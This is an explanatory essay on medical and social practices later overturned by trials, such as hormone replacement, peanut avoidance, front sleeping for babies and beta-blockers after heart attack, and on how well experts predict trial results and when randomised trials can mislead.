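Women have few heart attacks before the menopause and many more afterwards, when their oestrogen levels fall. Oestrogen tablets also improve cholesterol levels. Doctors reasoned that replacing the hormone would protect the heart, and large observational studies seemed to confirm it: women who took it had 30% to 50% fewer coronary events. By the 1990s hormone replacement was among the most commonly prescribed treatments in the United States.

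*Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports a Women's Health Initiative trial of combined hormones in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. The trial was due to last 8.5 years, but the investigators stopped it after an average of 5.2 years because the harms exceeded the benefits. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were 37 cases of coronary heart disease, compared with 30 on placebo, a rate ratio of 1.29. There were also eight more strokes, eight more clots in the lungs and eight more invasive breast cancers, but six fewer bowel cancers and five fewer hip fractures. The final coronary rate ratio was slightly lower, at 1.24, with a margin of error that just reached 1. The trial is therefore much better evidence against a large protective effect on the heart than for a definite coronary harm.

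A second trial gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy. According to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*, it had 10,739 participants, and the US National Institutes of Health stopped it early because oestrogen caused extra strokes and did not protect the heart.

Oxman, Chalmers and Dahlgren, in *Key concepts for informed health choices. 2.1*, suggest that the observational studies went wrong because poorer women were more likely to have heart disease and less likely to take hormones. They also use a New York trial of breast screening, which counted deaths from all causes over five years, to show how much people who accept preventive care can differ from those who refuse it.

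| Group | Women | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Offered screening and accepted | 20,200 | 22 |
| Offered screening and refused | 10,800 | 40 |
| All women offered screening | 31,000 | 28 |
| Not offered screening | 31,000 | 30 |

The offer of screening changed total deaths by at most two per 1,000. But anyone who compared the women who accepted with those who refused would have thought that screening cut deaths by 45%, about the same benefit that researchers credited to hormones in observational studies.

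Many specialists now think that the trial's result was correct for the women it studied but does not apply to women who start hormones earlier. Its participants were 63 on average, and most were long past the menopause. The "timing hypothesis" is that oestrogen protects arteries that are still healthy but does nothing for diseased ones, or harms them. *The impact of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular health in postmenopausal women* reports that among women who started early (before 60 or within ten years of the menopause), the coronary rate ratio was 0.76 for combined hormones, with a margin of error from 0.50 to 1.16. For oestrogen alone it was 0.59, from 0.38 to 0.90.

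Pooled trials gave similar results. *The multisystem impact of perimenopausal hormonal fluctuations on chronic disease risk* notes that a 2015 Cochrane review found little preventive benefit from hormone therapy overall, and more strokes and clots. But *Gender disparities in coronary artery disease* reports that women in the pooled trials who had started therapy within ten years of the menopause had about half the comparison groups' risk of coronary disease.

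These subgroup results are suggestive, but dividing a trial by age, years since the menopause and type of hormone will produce some favourable groups by chance. The ELITE trial tested timing directly. *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* reports that oestradiol slowed the thickening of artery walls in women who started within six years of the menopause, but not in women who started after ten. Artery thickness is a surrogate outcome, and even *Advancing evidence-based regulation*, which favours wider use of hormones, acknowledges this about such trials.

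In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration began removing its most prominent warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone products, and it approved the first six new labels in February 2026. The FDA cites randomised studies in which women who started hormones within ten years of the menopause had fewer fractures and deaths. The consumer group Public Citizen replies that the decision rested on opinion, with no new safety data, and that officials seemed to be promoting hormones for preventing heart disease, a use the agency has never approved. The two sides are partly discussing different uses. Hormones relieve hot flushes, and the risks are small for a healthy woman of 52 with bad symptoms. The observational studies were wrong about whether women without symptoms should take hormones to protect their hearts, and no large trial designed to test this has settled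 it for younger women.

### Peanuts

Around 2000, British and American authorities advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergy until the age of three, although no trial supported the advice. They reasoned that a child cannot become allergic to a food before being exposed to it, and that an older immune system would cope better.

In 2008, Gideon Lack and his colleagues published one reason for doubt, a comparison of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel. Israeli babies commonly ate a peanut snack before their first birthday, while British babies ate almost no peanut. About 1.85% of the British children were allergic to peanuts, compared with 0.17% of the Israeli children. That ratio of 11 exceeds Glasziou's threshold, but the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that eating peanut early prevents the allergy. American paediatricians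 withdrew their advice the same year for lack of evidence, but they did not tell parents to do the opposite.

Lack's team then ran a trial called LEAP, which randomised 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months with severe eczema, an egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until they were five. Among babies whose skin did not react to peanut at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided it became allergic, compared with 1.9% of those who ate it. That is a difference of 11.8 percentage points, so eating peanut prevented about one allergy for every eight or nine babies who ate it. Among babies whose skin already reacted slightly, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%.

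The cardiologist Mandrola (2025), in *The 10-year Anniversary of Medical Experts Biggest Flub*, calls this a story of groupthink and hubris. He points out that the established practice did about seven times worse than the alternative, a wider ratio than in CAST. Comparing the ratios alone is misleading, because the drugs in CAST killed people, while most children with a peanut allergy survive. But he is right that the experts gave plausibility too much weight. They overlooked the fact, easy to see now, that keeping peanut out of a baby's mouth doesn't keep it out of the house. Lack suspects that babies with eczema are exposed to peanut dust through broken skin, which may prime them for allergy, while eating peanut leads the immune system to tolerate it.

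### Babies on their fronts

Benjamin Spock warned that a baby on its back might choke on vomit, a typical view at the time. Experts recommended front sleeping in books and leaflets from the 1940s until the late 1980s, and hospital nurses reinforced the advice by laying premature babies on their fronts to help them breathe. Nobody tested whether the position was safe for healthy babies at home.

In 2005, Ruth Gilbert and her colleagues reviewed the evidence on babies' sleeping positions. They found that studies available by 1970 already showed that babies who slept on their fronts had about three times the odds of sudden unexplained death as babies who slept on their backs (margin of error 1.15 to 7.47). They estimated that a systematic review in 1970, followed by a change of advice, might have saved more than 10,000 babies in Britain and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and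 Australasia.

That estimate was made with hindsight. A ratio of 3 has an E-value of only 5.4, and the lower end of the 1970 margin of error was close to no effect, so a cautious doctor could have called the evidence against front sleeping weak. But the evidence for front sleeping was weaker, and parents had to choose some position.

Later evidence was much stronger, although it was also observational. Sudden infant deaths in the Netherlands rose after parents began putting babies to sleep on their fronts in the 1970s, and fell after doctors advised against it in 1987. Britain, New Zealand and the United States changed their advice over the next few years, and deaths fell there too. In the United States, the share of babies sleeping on their fronts dropped from about 70% in 1992 to 17% in 1998, and the rate of sudden infant death fell from 1.2 per 1,000 births in 1992 to 0.56 in 2001. Coroners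 were also reclassifying some deaths, and fewer mothers smoked, which may account for part of the fall, but neither change would explain why deaths rose and fell with the advice in one country after another.

So observational evidence overturned expert opinion without a randomised trial. A trial would have been possible in the 1950s, before anyone had reason to suspect that sleeping on the front was dangerous. If three in 1,000 babies die when put to sleep on their fronts and one in 1,000 when put on their backs, researchers would need about 8,000 babies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Instead, experts advised millions of parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts and did not record what happened.

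### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Unlike these cases, the newest candidate for a reversal, giving beta-blockers after a heart attack, was supported by trials from the start. Beta-blockers block adrenaline and similar hormones, which slows the heart and reduces its need for oxygen. *Bêtabloquants et infarctus du myocarde* (2025), a blog post by the French cardiologist Insuffisant Cardiologue, traces the practice to a successful trial in 1982. It also cites a 1999 analysis of 82 trials with more than 50,000 patients, in which beta-blockers reduced longer-term deaths by 23%.

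Most of those patients had their heart attacks before doctors had statins or could reopen a blocked artery quickly. Patients now usually lose less heart muscle. Four groups of researchers therefore randomly assigned new patients to receive a beta-blocker or no beta-blocker, leaving out anyone with heart failure or a badly weakened heart.

| Trial | Patients | Main outcome | Rate ratio (margin of error) |
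|---|---|---|---|
| CAPITAL-RCT, Japan | 801 | Death, heart attack, unstable angina or heart failure | 0.75 (0.47–1.16) |
| REDUCE-AMI, mainly Sweden | 5,020 | Death or heart attack | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| REBOOT, Spain and Italy | 8,438 | Death, heart attack or heart failure | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK, Norway and Denmark | 5,574 | Death or any of several major heart or circulation problems | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |

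The last two teams presented their results at the same congress session in August 2025 and drew opposite conclusions. Borja Ibáñez of REBOOT sees no evidence of benefit across his patients, while Eva Prescott of BETAMI-DANBLOCK says the benefit remains clinically relevant (American College of Cardiology, *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI*, 2025). In her trial, 14.2% of patients on beta-blockers had a bad outcome, against 16.3% of the others, so 48 patients would need treatment to prevent one bad outcome. Most of the difference came from heart attacks (American College of Cardiology, *To β or Not to β?*, 2026). Death rates were almost equal, at 4.2% and 4.4%.

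The trials disagree less than the headlines suggested, since their margins of error overlap. They also counted different events and, according to *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, enrolled patients whose hearts differed in strength. The investigators pooled their data to separate patients by ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. In *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction*, Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues (2025) analysed 17,801 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of those on beta-blockers died or had a heart attack or heart failure, compared with 8.3% of the rest. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, doctors would have to treat about 90 patients to prevent one such event. Among 1,885 patients with slightly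 weakened hearts (an ejection fraction of 40% to 49%), the figures were 10.7% with beta-blockers and 14.4% without, a worthwhile benefit.

Observational studies had again overstated the benefit. *Exploring the Impact of Beta-Blockers Post-Acute Myocardial Infarction in Patients with Preserved Ejection Fraction* pooled 13 of them with three trials and found that the odds of death were 27% lower on beta-blockers. In the trials that Kristensen and colleagues pooled, the two groups were nearly the same size, and 335 patients died on beta-blockers compared with 326 without them.

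Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, concludes that guidelines should stop routinely recommending beta-blockers for patients whose hearts pump normally and who have no other need for them. American guidelines still give the drugs their strongest recommendation after any heart attack, and European guidelines give a weaker one. Silvain and Procopi (2025), in *Beta blockers after MI*, argue instead that the drugs remain relevant for most patients. They cite ABYSS, a French trial that Johanne Silvain led, in which patients who stopped long-term treatment had more repeat heart attacks and hospital admissions than those who continued. Kristensen and colleagues read ABYSS differently, because stopping made no difference to a combined count of deaths, heart attacks, strokes and heart failure. A later Korean trial of 2,540 stable patients also supports Jernberg's conclusion,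 since 7.2% of those who stopped died, had another heart attack or went into hospital with heart failure, against 9% of those who continued (American College of Cardiology, *Stopping Beta-Blockers After Heart Attack is Safe for Low-Risk Patients*, 2026).

Jernberg has the stronger argument when it comes to patients whose hearts pump normally, though a small reduction in heart attacks remains possible. The doctors of the 1980s were not wrong, because their trials were sound. Patients have changed since then, and a practice that passed a fair test can need another one thirty years later.

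### Scared Straight and the boys of Cambridge and Somerville

In the 1970s, prisoners serving long sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began shouting at teenagers about the horrors of prison life to frighten them away from crime. A 1978 documentary, *Scared Straight!*, followed 17 of these teenagers and reported that 16 stayed out of trouble for the next three months. The film won an Oscar, and other states copied the programme.

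James Finckenauer, a criminologist at Rutgers University, ran a trial of the Rahway visits with 81 young people. Within six months, 41% of those who went to the prison had committed a new offence, compared with 11% of those who did not go. Some of the agencies that sent the teenagers broke the random assignment, so this result is unreliable on its own. Anthony Petrosino and his colleagues later found nine trials of such programmes, with 946 participants. In the seven with usable results, the visits raised the odds of a new offence by a factor of 1.68 (margin of error 1.20 to 2.36). Nobody is sure why, but the prisoners may have impressed the teenagers more than they frightened them, or the trips may have brought together young people who encouraged each other to offend.

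In Finckenauer's comparison group, 89% of teenagers stayed out of trouble for six months without visiting a prison, so the film's 16 out of 17 over three months is about what one would expect without the visit.

Richard Cabot, a Boston doctor, tried kindness instead. His Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began in 1939 with boys from poor districts of two Massachusetts towns. Staff matched the boys in pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. A counsellor visited each chosen boy and his family twice a month on average for about five years. Many of them also got tutoring, medical care or a place at summer camp.

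Joan McCord traced the 506 participants some thirty years later. The helped boys were about as likely as the others to have criminal records, but helped boys who had committed one crime were more likely to have committed another. The helped group also had more signs of alcoholism and serious mental illness, and had died younger on average. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so chance may have produced some of these differences. A follow-up published in 2019, by which time most of the men were dead, found no significant difference in mortality. The evidence of harm is therefore weaker than the programme's reputation suggests. But none of McCord's comparisons showed the intended benefit, though about two-thirds of the helped men told her that the programme had done them good.

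### How many social programmes work?

These two programmes are famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often others do. Large sets of trials commissioned by public funders are a better guide because they include unremarkable results. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, a non-profit group, reviewed the 90 educational programmes that the US government's Institute of Education Sciences had put through randomised trials since 2002. It found that 11 (12%) produced positive effects, while the rest had weak effects or none.

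In 2019, Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis reviewed 141 large British and American education trials involving more than 1.2 million pupils. The average gain was 0.06 of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil in the middle of a class of 100 up about two places. They judged 40% of the trials uninformative because the results were consistent with both a useful effect and no effect.

School programmes are probably selected for testing differently from the practices in the counts of medical reversals. Funders usually pay for a large trial because they think the programme is promising, so a low success rate can't be explained by researchers choosing to test doubtful ideas. But pupils in the comparison group still had teachers, lessons and sometimes a similar programme, so a trial that found no gain did not show that the teaching was worthless.

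### Why practitioners did not notice

Most of these effects were too small for anyone to notice in their own practice. Combined hormones caused about seven extra coronary cases for every 10,000 women treated for a year, so a doctor with 200 patients on them would see one extra case every seven years. A doctor who looked after 50 new babies a year, all sleeping on their fronts, would see one extra death in about ten years.

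Avoiding peanuts greatly increased children's risk of peanut allergy, but the effect appeared years after the advice. Doctors gave the advice to families in which they already expected allergies, so when a child became allergic, they could conclude that they had identified the right family instead of suspecting the advice.

Before the trials, doctors took encouragement from surrogate outcomes. Hormones improved cholesterol, much as the drugs in CAST had made heartbeats more regular. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe a similar case in cancer care, where doctors delivered chemotherapy directly into the liver's artery to treat bowel cancer that had spread there. Tumours shrank more often than with chemotherapy through a vein, but in a trial of 290 patients, median survival was 14.7 months with the arterial method and 14.8 months with the intravenous one.

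Harms are easy to miss when staff are watching for something else. Nurses used to put long compression stockings on stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial with more than 2,500 patients, 10% of those with stockings had clots, compared with 10.5% of those without, but 5% had side effects from treatment, compared with 1%. Staff checking only for clots would have seen none in 90% of the patients with stockings, so the treatment would have seemed to work.

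People who run programmes also hear mostly from those who are grateful. A counsellor in Cambridge could remember boys who had stayed out of prison and thanked him, and believe that the boys who went to prison would have done worse without his visits. Each of those boys had a partner who, because of the coin toss, was never visited by a counsellor, but finding out how the partners had done took McCord's search of the records thirty years later.

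## How well do experts predict the results of trials?

When a trial contradicts an accepted practice, doctors can easily come to believe that they had doubts all along, so researchers who want to measure intuition fairly have to ask for forecasts before anyone knows the result. Few have done so, and most of their studies are recent, but the results of past trials also provide indirect evidence of how much experts know in advance.

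### How often new treatments win

Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, collected 743 publicly funded trials, in four series, with 297,744 patients. Each series included consecutive trials, published or not, so the omission of unpublished failures could not distort the count. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and few did much better. The pooled ratio was 0.91 for the main outcome and 0.95 for deaths, where a ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. New treatments were no more likely to do better in recent trials than in those fifty years earlier, even though biologists had learned much about disease in between.

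We should expect just over half of trials to favour the new treatment if researchers run trials only when they are really uncertain which treatment is better. Suppose doctors agree to randomise patients only when they put the new treatment's chance of being better at between 40% and 60%. If those judgements are accurate, between 40% and 60% of trials will favour the new treatment, however good the doctors are at judging treatments that never reach a trial. The figure is a little above half probably because researchers propose treatments they have some reason to believe in. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that if those reasons were much stronger, reviewers would object to the trial and most patients would refuse a 50% chance of missing the better treatment.

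The sample covers less than 1% of all randomised trials, mostly in cancer, and excludes commercial trials. In an earlier analysis of published trials, 74% of commercially sponsored trials favoured the new treatment, compared with 56% of those with government or charitable funding. Companies may pick better treatments to test, but they may also choose weak comparisons or leave failures unpublished.

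Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the even split. Djulbegovic and colleagues take it to mean that investigators cannot predict results. *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* treats similar figures as a sign that forecasts late in a drug's development are fairly reliable, at least in the aggregate. Both conclusions can be true. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is right on average but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. However, the same split would appear if every investigator felt certain of success and half of them were wrong, so the only way to tell which is happening is to ask investigators what they expect.

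### Forecasts of medical trials

A forecaster may be good at predicting an effect's direction, its size, or which of several treatments will do best, without being good at all three. For example, someone who expects one drug to cut deaths by 30% and another by 20%, when the true figures are 6% and 4%, has the directions and the ranking right but overestimates both effects fivefold.

Jonathan Kimmelman's research group at McGill University has tested whether doctors can tell which trials will succeed. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to estimate the probability that each of five trials in their own subspecialty would achieve its main outcome. The specialists' average estimate was 34%, and 40% of the trials succeeded, so they knew roughly how often cancer trials fail.

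The specialists could not tell which trials would fail. Given one trial that succeeded and one that did not, they had about a 52% chance of rating the successful one higher, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers also used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better: a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the trial succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The specialists averaged 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Pooling their forecasts brought the score down to 0.25, but the pooled forecasts were still no better at separating successes from failures. The specialists may have a modest skill that went undetected because the sample of trials was small.

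People who run a trial know more about it than outsiders do. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the leaders of newly registered trials, of whom 740 replied, about one in six of those invited. They estimated the probability of a statistically significant result in favour of their treatment, and of recruiting enough patients and finishing on time.

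| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 104 | 60% | 43% |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72% | 13% |

The leaders had some ability to predict which trials would succeed. Given one successful trial and one unsuccessful one, there was about a 76% chance that the successful trial's leader had given the higher forecast. This may be partly because the trials were more varied than the cancer trials (about a fifth were not randomised), which would make them easier to tell apart. But the leaders were too optimistic, and their forecasts for the main outcome were no more accurate overall than always saying 50% (both give a Brier score of 0.25). Of the trials that they thought more likely than not to succeed, 44% failed. More than a third of the leaders gave a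 forecast of at least 90% or at most 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that is supposed to justify a trial.

In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues say earlier research suggests that experts have "no ability" to predict which treatments will fulfil their promise. That is a fair description of the cancer specialists' results, but it overstates how poorly the trial leaders did.

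In 2025 the non-profit Active Site randomised 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, either with the internet alone or with AI language models as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks within eight weeks. Thirty were biosecurity experts, 17 were virologists and 30 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

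| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about four successes in the group with AI models and five in the other, so the trial could not show whether the models of mid-2025 helped or hindered a little. It does rule out the typical forecast of 27%. If that forecast had been right, about 21 people with AI models would have been expected to finish, and a result as low as four would have been almost impossible.

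The virologists knew the most about laboratory work, but their predictions were furthest from the result, perhaps because they rarely see beginners work without supervision. However, there were only 17 virologists and they predicted a single trial, so this is weak evidence that knowing a subject makes people worse at making predictions about it.

### Forecasts of behavioural experiments

Social scientists have done better. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) ran an online experiment in which nearly 10,000 people did a tedious task under different incentives, such as higher pay or a comparison with other workers. They told 208 academics the results of three versions and asked them to predict the average score in 15 others. The correlation between the academics' average forecast and the results was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect.

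The average of the forecasts was out by 5% of the typical score, while a typical individual was out by 8%, and the average was more accurate than 96% of the individuals. Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Even the average of five forecasts was much more accurate than a single forecast. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. For example, most of the laboratory forecasters overestimated the novices, and so did each group's median.

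In DellaVigna and Pope's study, full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and academics who had published on an incentive were no better at predicting its effect. The academics predicted the size of effects better than students and online workers did, but were no better at ranking the incentives. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, against 0.83 for the academics' average. The workers misjudged how hard people would work overall but knew which incentives would make them work harder. A manager who only wants to know which incentive to use could therefore ask the workers.

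Ranking was much harder in an experiment on exercise, in which impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would do best. Katherine Milkman and her colleagues ran a "megastudy", a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at once on the same measured outcome (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*). According to *Megastudies*, a later review, 30 scientists from 15 American universities worked in small teams to design 54 programmes to get people to the gym, and tried them on 61,293 participants. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reports that 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. Only 8% still had a measurable effect after the four-week programmes ended. The best one offered tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout.

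The scientists presumably expected all their programmes to work, so 45% is a disappointing score for predicting direction. It is still far better than chance, because if none of the 54 programmes had any effect, we would expect only one or two significant increases. *Social experiments and the often-neglected role of theory* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, notes that researchers had overestimated the effects, and that the evidence on individual programmes was mixed even in such a large study.

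With around 1,100 people per programme, chance affects which one comes top. If half of the variation in the measured results were due to chance, even the predictions of a judge who knew every programme's true effect would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the results. The judges may therefore have been better at ranking the programmes than they appeared, but it is unclear by how much.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the largest collection of forecasts, which covers many kinds of study. It contains 53,298 forecasts of 100 projects posted on a public website, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast for a project was quite a good guide to its result. Academics did slightly better than other people, although expertise in the field made no difference. More confident forecasters were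 less accurate.

These forecasts are useful if people correct them for optimism. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking them and giving more weight to people with a good record. For example, if effects have typically turned out half as large as people predicted, a researcher given a forecast of ten points should plan a trial large enough to detect five. Even well-designed forecasts don't replace the study itself. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could predict which classic psychology findings would hold up when researchers repeated the experiments. Markets in which people bet on the outcomes predicted them to some extent, but repeating the experiments was much more informative.

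### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have long disagreed about expert intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they looked for the source of their disagreement and found that they largely agreed. They argued that intuition is mostly recognition. For example, a fire commander senses that a floor is about to collapse because the signs resemble those of earlier fires.

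Such recognition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the signs are reliably connected with what happens next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn the connection through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein added that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel sure when neither condition is met. *Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena*, an essay on an online forum, urges distrust of appealing theories about society, but likewise much less so where people get tight feedback on their theories and have to act on them.

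A surgeon stopping a bleed meets both conditions. In every patient, blood flows from a cut artery until someone closes it. When the surgeon applies a clamp, she sees within seconds whether the bleeding has stopped, and she sees this hundreds of times over her career. If she says that a clamp will hold, her colleagues have good reason to believe her.

A doctor might prescribe a blood pressure drug that lowers patients' risk of stroke over five years from 10% to 8%, preventing one stroke for every 50 patients treated. Among 100 patients on the drug, the doctor would see about eight strokes instead of ten, spread over five years, and could never identify the two people who were spared. Even if the doctor could compare them with 100 similar patients not taking the drug, the treated group would have at least as many strokes as the untreated group about 35% of the time by chance. Researchers would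 need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The doctor does get quick, clear feedback on blood pressure, and may become very good at lowering it. He can easily mistake this for skill at preventing strokes. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals often have real expertise in some tasks but not others, without knowing where the boundary lies. Similarly, the surgeon learns very little from her experience with clamps about whether the operation will help the patient live longer.

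Predicting trial results also fails to meet the two conditions. A cancer specialist may wait years for each result, and the next trial will test a different treatment. Practice alone may not be enough. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that repeat forecasters in general were not more accurate, although a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was.

### Forecasts on settled questions

Defenders of intuition can fairly reply to the forecasting studies that researchers mostly collect forecasts on open questions, just as they mostly run trials of treatments that somebody doubts. Suppose a doctor holds 100 beliefs about treatments. Eighty are obvious and correct, such as that stitches close a large wound, and the other 20 are no more accurate than coin flips. She is right on 90 of the 100, but she would score 50% in a study that asked only about those 20 open questions.

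The online experiment was less restricted to open questions, which may be partly why academics predicted it so well. Testing whether higher pay makes people work harder doesn't require an ethics committee to be uncertain about the answer, so the experiment could include easily predicted comparisons that a cancer trial would have to leave out.

The forecasting studies therefore can't show how often medical intuition is right overall. They are more relevant to a dispute about a particular treatment, because a treatment that some experts doubt is more like the questions in those studies than like stitches. A doctor who is certain that her disputed treatment is like stitches may be right, but her certainty is little evidence of it. Nearly a quarter of the trial leaders put their chance of success at 90% or more, and in the social science forecasts the most confident people tended to be the least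 accurate.

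## When does a randomised trial give a misleading answer?

Doctors often blame the trial when it finds no benefit from a treatment they feel certain about, and sometimes they are right. The best-known example is a second joke paper about parachutes, for which researchers ran the randomised trial that Smith and Pell had failed to find.

### Jumping from a parked aircraft

*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in which people jumped from a small plane or helicopter parked on the ground, randomly assigned to wear a parachute or an empty backpack. The researchers asked 92 people on aircraft whether they would take part by jumping at the current height and speed. Most were airline passengers who happened to be sitting near a researcher. Sixty-four refused, and the researchers judged another five unsuitable.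 The remaining 23, most of them the researchers themselves, agreed. Twelve wore a parachute and 11 a backpack. Nobody in either group died or had a serious injury, because the aircraft were parked and the average jump was from 0.6 metres, too low for any of the parachutes to open.

The parachute trial's result is correct for jumps of 0.6 metres but misleads anyone who applies it to higher ones. A reader could easily make that mistake by relying on the usual table of participants' characteristics, because the people who jumped were much like those who didn't in age, sex, weight and history of broken bones. The important differences were in height and speed, since those who didn't jump were at an average height of 9,146 metres, travelling at 800 kilometres an hour. A doctor who checks only whether a trial's patients match her own in age and sex could similarly overlook the feature that determines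 who benefits.

In *We jumped from planes without parachutes (and lived to tell the tale)* (The BMJ, 2018), four of the researchers explain that when doctors already believe in a treatment, often only low-risk patients join the trial, because doctors don't want to leave higher-risk patients' treatment to chance.

Enrolling only low-risk patients can hide a treatment's benefit in two ways. The treatment may do nothing for mild disease, just as a parachute does nothing for someone stepping off a parked plane. Or it may reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, but with too few bad outcomes for the trial to detect the reduction. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death. In a trial with 500 high-risk patients in each group, 100 might die without the drug and 50 with it, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce. With 500 low-risk patients in each group, 10 might die without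 it and 5 with it. A useless drug would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, in about three trials out of ten.

Yeh and colleagues still consider trials the gold standard for most new treatments. They recommend running trials before a treatment becomes routine, while doctors are still willing to randomise, and reporting how the people who took part differed from those who did not. But when Xu and Prasad classified 31 papers citing the 2018 trial, they found that 11 (35%) called trials unreliable because of bad design or conflicts of interest, compared with 8% of the papers citing Smith and Pell.

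### Stents for narrowed kidney arteries

Specialists who put stents in narrowed kidney arteries have used this argument seriously. According to an interview published by Medical Xpress (2013), doctors from the 1980s onwards reported patients whose blood pressure or kidney function improved dramatically once the artery was open. Over the next 20 years, American doctors did tens of thousands of these procedures, although no trial had shown a benefit.

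After two trials, ASTRAL and the smaller STAR, found no benefit from stents in narrowed kidney arteries, White (2011) defended stents in *The Need for Randomized Trials to Prove the Safety and Efficacy* by comparing them to parachutes. He imagined jumping from a footstool, a second-storey window and an aircraft at 10,000 feet. A trial would be ethical only for the window, because that is the only jump where anyone is unsure whether a parachute would help. He argued that stents are likewise useless for slight narrowing and plainly useful for a patient with two arteries narrowed by 90% whose lungs suddenly fill with fluid. In his view, the trials had tested patients with too little narrowing to gain much from a stent. He also complained that inexperienced doctors had placed some of the stents, and that researchers had judged the narrowing by eye from X-ray images, which tends to exaggerate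 it.

White was largely right about who took part. O'Keeffe, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Long Term Outcomes After Renal Revascularization for Atherosclerotic Renovascular Disease*, report that ASTRAL enrolled only patients whose doctors were unsure about stenting, and that 41% of them had arteries narrowed by less than 70%. Some patients who might have benefited were also missing from both ASTRAL and a later American trial, CORAL, because their doctors kept them out. CORAL screened 5,322 people and 947 (18%) joined, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Cardiovascular Outcomes in Renal Atherosclerotic Lesions* (2014), though many of the rest may not have qualified.

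Neither trial found a benefit. *Stenting and medical therapy for atherosclerotic renal-artery stenosis* (2013) reports that over a median of 43 months in CORAL, 35.1% of patients with stents and 35.8% of those on drugs alone died of heart or kidney disease or had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The rate ratio was 0.94 (margin of error 0.76 to 1.17). In ASTRAL's long-term results, the ratio for a similar combined outcome was 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17). John Bittl's editorial on CORAL, quoted on an NEJM blog, calls stenting "futile for the target population enrolled in the study", which leaves open whether it helps other patients.

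The trials' data offer a partial test of White's explanation. If stents failed because the sickest patients did not take part, stents should have helped the sicker participants more. Murphy, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Renal Artery Stent Outcomes*, looked for this pattern in CORAL and found that stents did no better in patients with tighter narrowing, higher blood pressure or a bigger drop in pressure across the narrowed section. White had recommended that last measurement as the best way to choose patients.

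ASTRAL gives stents a little more support. Green, Cleland and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Selection for Revascularization of Atherosclerotic Renal Artery Stenosis*, selected 214 patients with narrowing of at least 70% on both sides, or in the artery to their only working kidney. Of those assigned to stents, 57% died or had a serious heart or kidney event within five years, against 66% of the others. The adjusted rate ratio was 0.70, with a margin of error from 0.50 to 0.99. Among patients with severe narrowing on one side only, the ratio was 1.06.

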